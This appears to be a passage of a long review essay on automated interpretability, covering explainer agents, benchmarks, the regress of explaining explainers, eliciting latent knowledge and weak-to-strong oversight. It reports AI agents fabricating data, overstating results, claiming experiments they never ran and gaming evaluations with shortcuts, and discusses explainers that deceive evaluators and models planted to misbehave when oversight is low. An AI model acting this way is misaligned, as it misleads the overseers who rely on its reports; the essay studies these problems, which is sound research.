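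Fan and colleagues then applied the parts of the repair separately. The change to layer 30 alone brought accuracy to 55 per cent, while the other 19 changes alone left the copy broken. The model had identified the right cause, but its unnecessary changes made the repair worse. The test was fairly easy because only very strong noise broke the model, and noise that strong made the damaged weights stand out. A behaviour learned in training is unlikely to show up as one enormous number.

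When the model worked on its own undamaged weights, the main problem was again that responses ran out of tokens. In eight sessions, the researchers let the model test an edit on reserved problems before deciding whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in the other three. The best edit added 0.5 to one type of bias in every layer of a certain kind, which raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Each session started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another.

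This improvement is useful, but changing one setting uniformly doesn't require much understanding of how the model solves problems. An earlier edit was closer to an explanation. The model compared its activations on 20 responses that finished with those on 20 that didn't, found the direction between the two averages at layer 8, and weakened it by 5 per cent. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points.

Smaller models in the family did much worse. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. The 4-billion and 9-billion-weight models added random noise to their weights, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero, even though its own tests had shown that the edited model solved nothing. Using the test results well seems to have mattered as much as having access to the weights.

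### Compared with the largest models

The largest network that Astra read without tools has about 172,000 weights. Kimi K3 has 16 million times as many. Even if each weight took only one token, a language model with a million-token context window would have to read Kimi K3 in 2.8 million pieces, and no piece would show how it connects to the rest.

Size matters less with Python, because a program can search all the weights and return a short summary. Kimi K3 is about a hundred times larger than the 27-billion-weight model that Fan and colleagues used, but a program could find the largest weight in every matrix of either model. The difficulty is knowing what to compute. A program can easily search for an outlier or a looping direction once someone has thought of it, but Astra found no calculation that revealed sycophancy in a model with 270 million weights.

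Explainers that read activations avoid most of this problem because they need only a few lists of numbers from one layer. The length of each list depends on the width of the subject model, not on its total number of weights. These explainers can therefore work on much larger models, but only for inputs that a researcher has thought to try.

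## Agents that carry out the investigation

An interpretability agent chooses for itself which inputs to try and what to compute. It is a language model that plans and runs its own experiments on a subject model, usually by writing code or calling ready-made tools. It works in a loop:

1. Form a hypothesis about what some part of the subject model does.
2. Choose a tool and an input that could show the hypothesis to be wrong.
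3. Run the experiment.
4. Keep, revise or drop the hypothesis, and repeat.
5. Report a conclusion when new experiments stop changing it or the budget runs out.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 searched for a feature that represents cats. One candidate had an activation of about 33 on sentences about cats. The agent then tried phrases that contain the letters "cat" but are unrelated to the animal. The activation was 44 on "Copycat killer" and 25 on "Catalytic converter", so the agent rejected the candidate and chose another. An explainer that writes a description from a fixed set of texts can't test new phrases like these.

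MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues built in 2024 to study vision models, was an early agent of this kind. It generates and edits images to find out what a neuron responds to. In earlier systems, people decided which experiments to run and a language model only interpreted the results.

### Finding features and revising descriptions

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system with two loops. The discovery loop starts from a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text". An agent writes prompts with and without Spanish, a program records every feature's activation on them, and statistical tests pick out the features that are more active on the Spanish prompts. A language model then screens these candidates. For Semitic languages, the tests returned 3,394 candidates and the screening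 kept six.

The explanation loop starts with one feature and a one-shot description of it. The agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the description is right and 12 similar texts that shouldn't, then runs them all through the subject model. It scores the description on seven measures, including versions of the detection and fuzzing tests, and uses the weakest results to write a revision. It does this up to four times. One feature's original description was about knowledge and understanding of technology, and the revisions correctly added that the feature responds to informal French.

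With GPT-4o mini as the agent, one of the revisions ranked above the original description for 64 per cent of features. The figure was 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates don't show that revising improves a typical description, because each original was compared with four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80 per cent of the time. Gemini and Claude are close to that level, and GPT-4o mini is below it.

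The scores are also noisy. Two revisions for the French feature have almost the same meaning, but they scored very differently. On the texts written to test one of them, the feature was 2.2 standard deviations more active where it should have been, while on the texts for the other, it was 0.7 standard deviations less active there. The result seems to depend heavily on which 24 texts the agent writes.

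### Searching for one concept

Tan and colleagues tested ten agents on a task closer to the discovery loop. Each agent had to find the feature that best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese or clinical symptoms, in a dictionary of 131,072 features for Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. It could submit up to 64 texts at a time and see which features they activated. There were 20 concepts, and for each one the researchers had a reference feature from Neuronpedia that experts had selected. They scored the agent's choice in three ways:

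- Rank compares how prominent the two features are on texts about the concept. If r is the average position of the agent's feature when all features are ordered by activation, and R is that of the expert's, the score is 100 × 2R/(r + R).
- Activation measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from other texts, from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect.
- Steering measures whether strengthening the feature makes the model write about the concept. GPT-4o rates the output from 0 to 4, and the score is 100 × (T − T₀)/4. T is the rating with the feature, and T₀ is the rating with no change or with a random direction, whichever is higher.

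| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's feature | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The best agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that distinguish texts, but the agents' features had only about half as much effect on the model's output as the experts' did. Some of that gap may come from the set-up, because the researchers adjusted the steering strength of the agents' features to limit garbled output but used a strength fixed in advance for the experts' features.

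A feature that works can also get a low rank score. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert's (88.8 against 85.0). But the feature activates weakly, so it scored 4 for rank and 64 overall. Whether it is a worse choice than the expert's depends on its intended use.

Other mistakes are harder to excuse because the agents designed good experiments and then misread the results. Claude Opus 5 compared a Portuguese sentence with its English translation and submitted its candidate feature even though it was more active on the English (4.5 against 3.8). GLM-5.2 was looking for a symptom feature, and its candidate had an activation of 70 on a medical history without any symptoms. The agent dismissed this as negligible in its report. Tan and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

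### Why published explanations are a poor answer key

*SAEScientist-Bench* uses an expert's choice as the standard. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) started with the same approach in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* but ended up arguing against it. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, has to explain what each component does in a circuit that researchers have already located. One of the circuits performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

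For each component, the agent starts with attention patterns and a readout of which tokens the component's layer already favours. It proposes three to five hypotheses and requests further experiments, including patching and prompts it writes itself. For example, it tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to test whether one attention head depends on the act of giving. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 matched the agent's descriptions to those in published studies of six circuits.

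The agent agreed with the human researchers fairly often, though rarely completely. But a one-shot version, in which Claude received a fixed batch of results and ran no experiments, did about as well. Haklay and colleagues think the comparison is flawed, though the result could also mean that choosing experiments has no benefit.

Scoring agents by whether they agree with published explanations can mislead, partly because those explanations can be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described an attention head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. On 150 ordinary texts, the head gave the previous token the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. An agent that reported this would lose marks for disagreeing with the published explanation.

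The model may also have memorised the answers. When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit, it listed specific heads and their roles from memory. The problem was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper. For another circuit, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism without any experiments.

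To see how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers corrupted the experimental results on the IOI task:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

As noise increased, accuracy stayed about the same until α reached roughly 0.7 and then dropped considerably. Claude was therefore using the evidence, because the noise would hardly have mattered if it were only reciting from memory. The stable accuracy before the drop is ambiguous, because Claude could have been filling gaps from memory or could still have seen the real pattern through the noise.

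### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need a human answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model's output. A head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (KQ) and another that determines what information it passes on (OV). The test swaps each set separately and measures how far the next-token probabilities move:

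distance = ½ × (√JSD for the KQ swap + √JSD for the OV swap)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. The silhouette score measures this for each head as (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

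| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI in GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI in Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups score best or tie for best, so the human researchers had found some real structure. The agent's groups are better than random but not very coherent on average. They vary a lot between runs, and the agent's best grouping for the acronym circuit scored 0.30, well above the published one. A researcher could therefore run the agent several times and keep the most coherent result.

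Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept. It checks only how the agent groups the heads, so an agent could group them correctly and still be wrong about what they do. The test could also miss a real similarity, because two heads might do the same job on information that the model encodes differently, and swapping them would then disrupt the output.

### Circuits that people designed

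Another way to avoid memorised answers is to use circuits that nobody has written about. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting. The role of each of the 163 components is known from these programs. They left out the IOI circuits because models might have memorised them.

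The agent HyVE observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests that hypothesis with an intervention, trying up to three hypotheses per component. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it chose the right one of five general roles for 79 per cent of components. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it worked out what the whole circuit does in 83 per cent of cases. Detailed descriptions were harder, and the best model averaged 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

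The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. Most failures came in testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52 per cent of its code ran without errors, compared with 93 per cent of Claude's.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without telling it how to proceed. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE did with the same model, but it ran an intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. A correct answer about the task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has investigated the mechanism. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to examine the code and data behind interpretability research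 as well as its conclusions, though these agents would need to be evaluated too.

Success on small designed networks may not carry over to ordinary models. Khan and colleagues tried HyVE on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude described eight components correctly, GPT-5.4 six, and Gemini only one, though Gemini had written the best descriptions for the small networks. Gemini often treated signals that were merely correlated with the answer as causes of it.

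### What internal access adds

Claude Code succeeded without loading the network, which raises the question of how much an agent gains from looking inside a model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule that uses one to four of ten fields. In one scenario, a model might break a policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

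Some versions of the model also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to cite a false rule based on other fields, and some were not trained to explain them. The explainer saw ten decisions, usually with one other source of information, and had to predict the model's other decisions. GPT-5.1 worked out a rule and GPT-4.1 applied it. The explainer is a fixed procedure rather than a full agent because it can't choose its own inputs.

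| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | Truthful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model to explain itself worked best when its explanations were truthful. Otherwise, the best method was relevance patching, a refinement of gradients. Gradients estimate how much a small change to each field would alter the model's decision. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

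The methods that failed detected the fields but did not show whether the model used them. In relevance patching, whether a field was in the hidden rule accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in scores. In a method that reads predictions from the middle layers, this accounted for 2 per cent of the variation, while 47 per cent depended on which field was scored.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add:

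gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's decision, beyond what the examples, the explanation and the new input reveal. A tool that only repeats what is visible from outside has I = 0 and can't help, however accurate its output is. A program with no access to the model's internals took a vote among simple rules that fitted the ten decisions. It scored 77.1 per cent without explanations and 78.5 per cent with misleading ones. The form of the rules was built into the program, which gave it an advantage, but its score suggests that GPT-5.1 could have got more out of the examples.

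*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviour that arose on its own, unlike the planted behaviour in *Pando*. One agent reads a model's responses, picks out something unexpected, and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma kept making a coding error, apparently because the parameter names were misleading. Another agent then sees the original transcript and predicts whether a particular edit, such as renaming the parameters, would change the behaviour. The researchers know the answer because they have run the edited prompt.

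Some of these predictors could also query the model's activations up to five times through an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None did better than a predictor that only read the transcript. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

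The tools may be more useful for behaviour that a transcript doesn't reveal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that activation oracles were the most helpful internal tool for uncovering planted behaviours, though some tools that only prompted the model did better. The Transformer Circuits Thread paper on natural language autoencoders reports that these autoencoders helped agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Karvonen and colleagues still treat causal claims as only suggestive if they rest on such readings alone.

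### Labour saved and checking left to do

Agents are cheaper and faster than people. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's explanation loop takes about three minutes and $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini. At that rate, explaining the 34 million features in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost about $207,000. A thousand copies of the agent would finish in ten weeks, while one person would need 2,800 years.

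They also applied the discovery loop to the neurons of a small transformer in which most weights are zero. In under two minutes, it found two of four neurons that researchers had taken about a day to identify by hand. The comparison somewhat favors the loop, because the prompts were already sorted into single-quoted and double-quoted strings, the distinction that these two neurons represent.

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes human verification of results as the main bottleneck in the company's own use of agents. The agents tended to interpret results too optimistically. Some made up data when they couldn't obtain the real dataset, presented poor results as "meaningful signal", or accepted a perfect score that came from a bug. A second model acting as a critic caught some of these errors. Goodfire expects many such errors to disappear as models improve, but much newer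 models still misread experiments in *SAEScientist-Bench*.

An agent's logs make some of its work easier to check. A person can rerun the code and confirm, for example, that a feature had an activation of 4.5 on an English sentence, without trusting the agent. It is harder to tell whether the agent left out an experiment that would have refuted its conclusion, because the person has to think of that experiment first.

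## The objection that the explainer needs its own explanation

A person who can't check everything an agent did has to rely on the agent to some extent, and the agent is a language model that nobody fully understands. Several writers have turned this into a general argument against using AI to explain AI. It goes roughly like this:

1. People can't work out how a large trained network operates without an explainer.
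2. Any explainer that is good enough is itself a large trained network.
3. Nobody should rely on a system's output until someone has explained how the system works.
4. So another explainer has to explain the explainer, yet another has to explain that one, and so on without end.
5. Therefore nobody can ever rely on an explanation of a large network.

The Netherlands eScience Center's *Let us simplify before we try to explain* (2019) predicts that, with competing explanation models to choose from, researchers will be asked why a particular one deserves trust, and then "we will need to develop models that 'explain' the explainability models". This is an admitted exaggeration, and the article's main aim is to discourage people from building networks that are more complex than the problem needs. *Explaining to humans* (2019), on the blog Conscious Entities, considers a Google researcher's tool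 for interpreting neural networks and predicts that if the tool is itself a neural network, "the same worries will recur on another level". Suzen's *Resolution of the dilemma in explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) asks, "Who is going to explain the explainer?"

Premise 2 isn't always true, since some explainers are short programs that calculate gradients or ablate neurons. But many of the methods that scale best do use large models, so the argument depends mostly on premise 3, which combines three complaints:

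- **Understanding:** nobody knows how the explainer works.
- **Trust:** nobody knows whether its output is true.
- **Testing:** nobody knows whether the test of its output is sound.

### Relying on things we don't understand

People rely on many instruments that they could not build or explain. In the 1840s, astronomers inferred from irregularities in Uranus's orbit that there must be another planet, and calculated where it should be. In September 1846, Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune about one degree away. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how a better instrument can make a hidden fact observable. An astronomer who knew nothing about lenses could still believe the result, because the telescope showed familiar planets where they ought to be and agreed with a calculation that did not depend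 on it.

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's view that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person at a particular time. A telescope is opaque to most of its users but not to its maker, whereas a large language model used as an explainer is opaque to everyone. But people have also relied on things that nobody understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, because they could see that it brought fevers down.

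A good record does not guarantee that an explainer will work on a new kind of model. Conscious Entities points out that neural networks in general can fail suddenly and badly after a long run of successes. Knowing how an explainer works helps people predict where it will fail. That is a good reason to want an explanation of it, but the results it has already produced aren't worthless without one.

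Even an explainer that people fully understand can mislead them about the model it explains. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) discusses the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model, one of the easiest kinds of model to understand. But because the input variables are correlated, race can be important in the linear model without being important in COMPAS.

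The complaint about understanding therefore doesn't imply the complaint about trust. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic explanations as falsifiable and argue that how well one fits a model is a well-defined question. If so, the fit depends on the explanation and the subject model, not on whether a person, a language model or a lucky guess produced the explanation.

### An explainer that learns what people would believe

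The complaint about trust is harder to answer when training rewards the explainer for convincing people. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Because some plans are too complicated for people to follow, a second part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The explainers described earlier answer questions about activations in much the same way.

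People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would answer all of those cases correctly. A direct translator translates what the predictor has computed into human terms. A human simulator computes what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
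|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief openly takes it | An empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a convincing fake | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

Training on the cases in the top two rows gives the honest reporter and the human simulator the same score, so it doesn't favour the honest one. If the people who supply the answers make mistakes, training can even favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes and scores better.

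Suppose people train an explainer for neural networks by rating its explanations of small networks, which they can check, and then use it on a large one. It might have learned to describe what the network computes, or what the raters would conclude from the evidence they can see. Both would get the same ratings as long as the raters' conclusions were right. Replacing the raters with a program would not solve the problem, because the explainer can learn to satisfy the program instead. An explainer could also mislead people deliberately, and good ratings on easy cases would not rule this out.

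Christiano and colleagues tried several remedies and found a possible failure for each. For example, someone could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the correct answers. This catches a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates the best conclusion any human could reach. That reporter would still fail if the AI used physics that people don't know. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

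Friedl and colleagues turned the problem into mathematics and proved two results about it:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally will be one that simulates the evaluator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such an agent, provided that it has no preference among agents that do equally well.

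One example is an agent that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, the agent could learn to recognise either correct code or code that the engineer would call correct. Its judgments would differ between the two cases only when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorems rule out a guarantee but don't show how often training goes wrong. Christiano and colleagues also look for worst cases, rejecting a method if they can think of a single plausible situation in which it fails. Real training favours some equally accurate networks over others. It might favour the direct translator, perhaps because translating is simpler than simulating a person, but nobody has shown that it reliably does.

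The results also assume that feedback depends only on the agent's behaviour and on what the evaluator can observe. An evaluator can observe more by intervening on the subject model. For example, the evaluator can set neuron B to zero and check the explainer's prediction against what the network does, rather than against what people believed it would do. But there will probably always be some questions that no available experiment can settle.

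### Mistakes that models share

If one explainer might be wrong, a researcher can ask another. This works only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Barez and colleagues list several risks of automated interpretability, and most of them involve mistakes that nobody is in a position to notice:

- **Error propagation:** an explainer with a systematic fault repeats it in every feature it describes.
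- **Loss of human judgement:** people bring scepticism, knowledge of the subject and basic sanity checks, which automated systems lack or handle poorly.
- **Automation bias:** a report that looks thorough encourages people to trust it too much. Language models may also leave out negative results or tell researchers what they seem to want to hear.
- **Spurious feedback loops:** if researchers use automated explanations to improve models, and then use those models as explainers, errors can reinforce themselves. Scores could rise without any gain in understanding.

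The survey presents these as concerns and does not measure how common they are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured something close to the first. They had pairs of language models judge the same claims and counted false agreements, in which both models accept the same false claim. The rate depends on three numbers:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

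Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose an explainer accepts 5 per cent of false claims and a checker accepts 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, 0.5 per cent of false claims pass both models, so the checker catches nine in ten of the explainer's mistakes. If ρ is 0.28, 2.3 per cent pass both, and the checker catches about half.

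A correlation of 0.28 is realistic, since Gorbett and colleagues found that value for small classifiers that read the models' activations, across 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights. These classifiers had fewer false agreements than the models' written answers (9.1 per cent against 13.3), but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers, so looking inside a model didn't provide an independent check.

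Choosing models from different families did little to reduce false agreements. With one type of classifier, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreements fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, false agreements rose slightly. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

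Better models may make this worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar errors among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base design. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. However, the human figures come from different questions, and surprising events may account for part of the 0.77 because they make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

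None of these studies tested explanations of neural networks, where the correlations could be higher or lower. They do suggest treating agreement and disagreement between explainers differently. If two explainers contradict each other, at least one is wrong and a researcher knows which explanations to check, but if they agree, they may both be right or may have made the same mistake.

### Testing the test

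In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) argued that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them. Tan's group was building MechEvalAgent, an agent that reviews the work of interpretability agents by checking whether the code follows the plan, whether another agent can reproduce the results, and whether the findings carry over to new cases. In some of the work under review, an agent had claimed to run ablations that were not in its code. In another case, an agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had started with. Tan acknowledged that "we also do not know how to evaluate a MechEvalAgent."

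The objection is more serious for some of the reviewing agent's checks than for others. If the agent reports that an ablation is missing, a person can check the code. It is much harder to check the agent's judgement of whether a finding generalises because, as Tan points out, human reviewers disagree about what generalising means. A finding could carry over to another task, another model or a similar context, and without agreement on which of these counts, there is no right answer to compare the agent's judgement with.

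Sociologists of science call a similar loop the experimenter's regress. To know whether a new instrument works, scientists need to know what a correct reading looks like, and they may need a working instrument to find that out. They usually get out of the loop by trying the instrument on something they already know. Interpretability researchers did this when they scored descriptions of networks with random weights. The high scores exposed a weakness in the test, and nobody had to explain the language model that did the scoring to find it.

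An explainer that passes every known test can still fail on new cases, so this objection to testing can't be fully answered. But the same objection applies to every experimental science, and it is a reason to use more varied tests rather than to consider testing pointless.

### Where a chain of explanations can lead

Philosophers have studied this kind of regress since antiquity. The sceptic Agrippa argued that a chain of reasons must go on forever, circle back on itself, or stop at a claim for which nobody gives a reason. People have proposed or built something like each of these for AI.

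Requiring an evaluator for every evaluator would create an endless chain, but an endless chain isn't always a problem. Arithmetic works even though every whole number has a larger one after it. A chain causes trouble when each step has to wait for the next. If nobody may use an explainer until someone has explained it, and that explanation has to wait for another, nobody can ever start. But if the explainer has already passed good tests, people can use it whether or not anyone later explains it.

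The simplest circular case is a model that explains itself. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that when people ask a model why it gave an answer, the reply is another run of the same model, with no necessary connection to the computation behind the answer. Training can make such self-reports more accurate, but other evidence is still needed. OpenAI's use of GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator was only partly circular, because the real activations came from GPT-2.

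Larger circles of explanation can be more useful. The philosopher Susan Haack compares knowledge to a crossword, in which the entries support each other where they cross. An activation reader, a sparse autoencoder and an attribution graph might support each other in this way. But crossword entries must also match their clues, and words that fit together perfectly can still be wrong. Explainers that share errors could easily produce explanations that are consistent with each other but false.

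Suzen proposes ending the regress of explainers by building no explanation model, not even a linear one, and querying the subject model directly. If a bank's model rejects an applicant, one can enter the same application with a higher income and see whether the answer changes. The result is an observation, so no explainer has to be trusted. But the method covers only the applications someone has tried, and it doesn't show how the model arrives at its decisions.

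Agrippa objects that stopping points are arbitrary. This objection is fair when the chain of explanations stops at a model because it seems reliable, but less convincing when it stops at an experiment that anyone can repeat or a program short enough to read. A determined sceptic can doubt those too, but would then have to doubt most of science and engineering.

Asking less of the explainer also makes it easier to stop the regress of explanations. Conscious Entities points out that the Google tool was meant only to pick out clearly faulty systems, not to certify that a system is reliable. If an explainer reports that a medical network relies on a hospital's logo in the corner of its X-rays, a person can cover the logo and check whether the network's output changes. A report that nothing is wrong is much harder to confirm, because it depends on how thoroughly the explainer looked.

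### Chains of smaller explainers

A chain could also end at a model small enough for people to understand. Suppose a model can explain another that is ten times its size. A network with a trillion weights would need an explainer with 100 billion, which would need one with 10 billion, and so on. Six steps lead to a network with a million weights. If each explanation has a 95 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is:

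0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

The chance that all six links are right depends on the assumption that they fail independently. It would be 70 per cent if no two links ever failed together, and 95 per cent if all six always failed together. But in the second case, any mistake would affect every link, so no link could be used to detect an error in another.

The final explanation can also be true when a link is broken. The 100-billion-weight explainer may describe the subject model correctly even if someone has misunderstood the explainer. The 74 per cent is the chance that the whole argument for trusting the description is sound. Testing the description directly could give more confidence than that, without relying on the other five links.

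A network with a million weights is also far too large to stop at. ARC could not fully explain a network with 432 weights, and the one it explained completely had 10. Getting from a trillion weights to 10 takes eleven steps, which lowers the chance to 57 per cent. The explainers would become too small to write useful descriptions long before the last step.

Most explainers so far have been larger than what they explain, including GPT-4, which was used to explain GPT-2, and Atkinson's weight reader. The small explainer that Choi and colleagues trained is an exception, but it was about the same size as the model it described. More capable explainers have also tended to score better, so a chain in which each explainer is ten times smaller than its subject looks unpromising.

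Another kind of chain shrinks the task instead of the model. AI assistants would break a hard question into easier ones, and those into easier ones still, until people could check each piece. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this works, but argue that discovering patterns through training may take far less computation than explaining them. For example, training a network to predict how a protein folds could take much less computation than training one that can also explain why it folds that way. The assistants might then never catch up with what the subject model has learned.

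### Weak supervisors of strong models

There is more evidence on whether weaker models can supervise stronger ones than on whether they can explain them. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* studied chains in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Its estimates come from four games, including a debate in which a weaker model judges the arguments of stronger ones. A single step works best when the game favours the stronger model, but extra steps help when it favours the overseer, and the best number of steps rises with the total gap between the first overseer and the final model. In all four games, the chance of success falls close to zero once that gap reaches about 1,000 points on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten times out of eleven. That result is a long extrapolation, because the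 models listed in the study span only 274 points.

Training gives a more hopeful picture. In 2023, OpenAI found that strong models trained on a weak model's labels consistently did better than the weak model. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4, which outperformed GPT-2 on language tasks after training on GPT-2's labels. Researchers often measure the effect like this:

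performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best possible student − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, and the student scores 75 when trained on the teacher's labels but could score 80 with correct ones, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to improve this figure for a student with 4 billion weights and a teacher with half a billion, which is close to one step of the tenfold chain. Two researchers spent seven days on it and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on new maths tasks but only 0.47 on coding. The method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

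Even the best of these results don't show that a weak model can explain a strong one. The student usually knows how to do the task already, and the teacher's labels bring out this knowledge. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists a detectable signal from earlier training and a reasonably informative teacher among the conditions for the effect. A subject model can't correct a weak explainer's description of it the way a strong student can make up for its teacher's mistakes.

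Weak models may be more useful as critics. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) argues that criticising an answer is easier than solving the task or judging the answer as a whole, and that even a weak model's criticism can help a stronger model as long as it isn't misleading. Similarly, a small model might be unable to explain a feature but able to find a sentence on which an existing explanation fails. A program can then test the sentence by running it through the subject model, so the result doesn't depend on how capable the critic is.

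The copies of Claude also showed how much depends on the test. On the maths tasks, one of them noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On a coding task, another was supposed to predict whether the code worked, but ran it instead. Anthropic caught and disqualified both by examining what the copies had done, without needing to explain Claude. It expects that catching such shortcuts may get harder as models' ideas become more difficult to follow, and in its full account of the study it identifies evaluation design as the new bottleneck.

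## Checking an explanation without understanding the explainer

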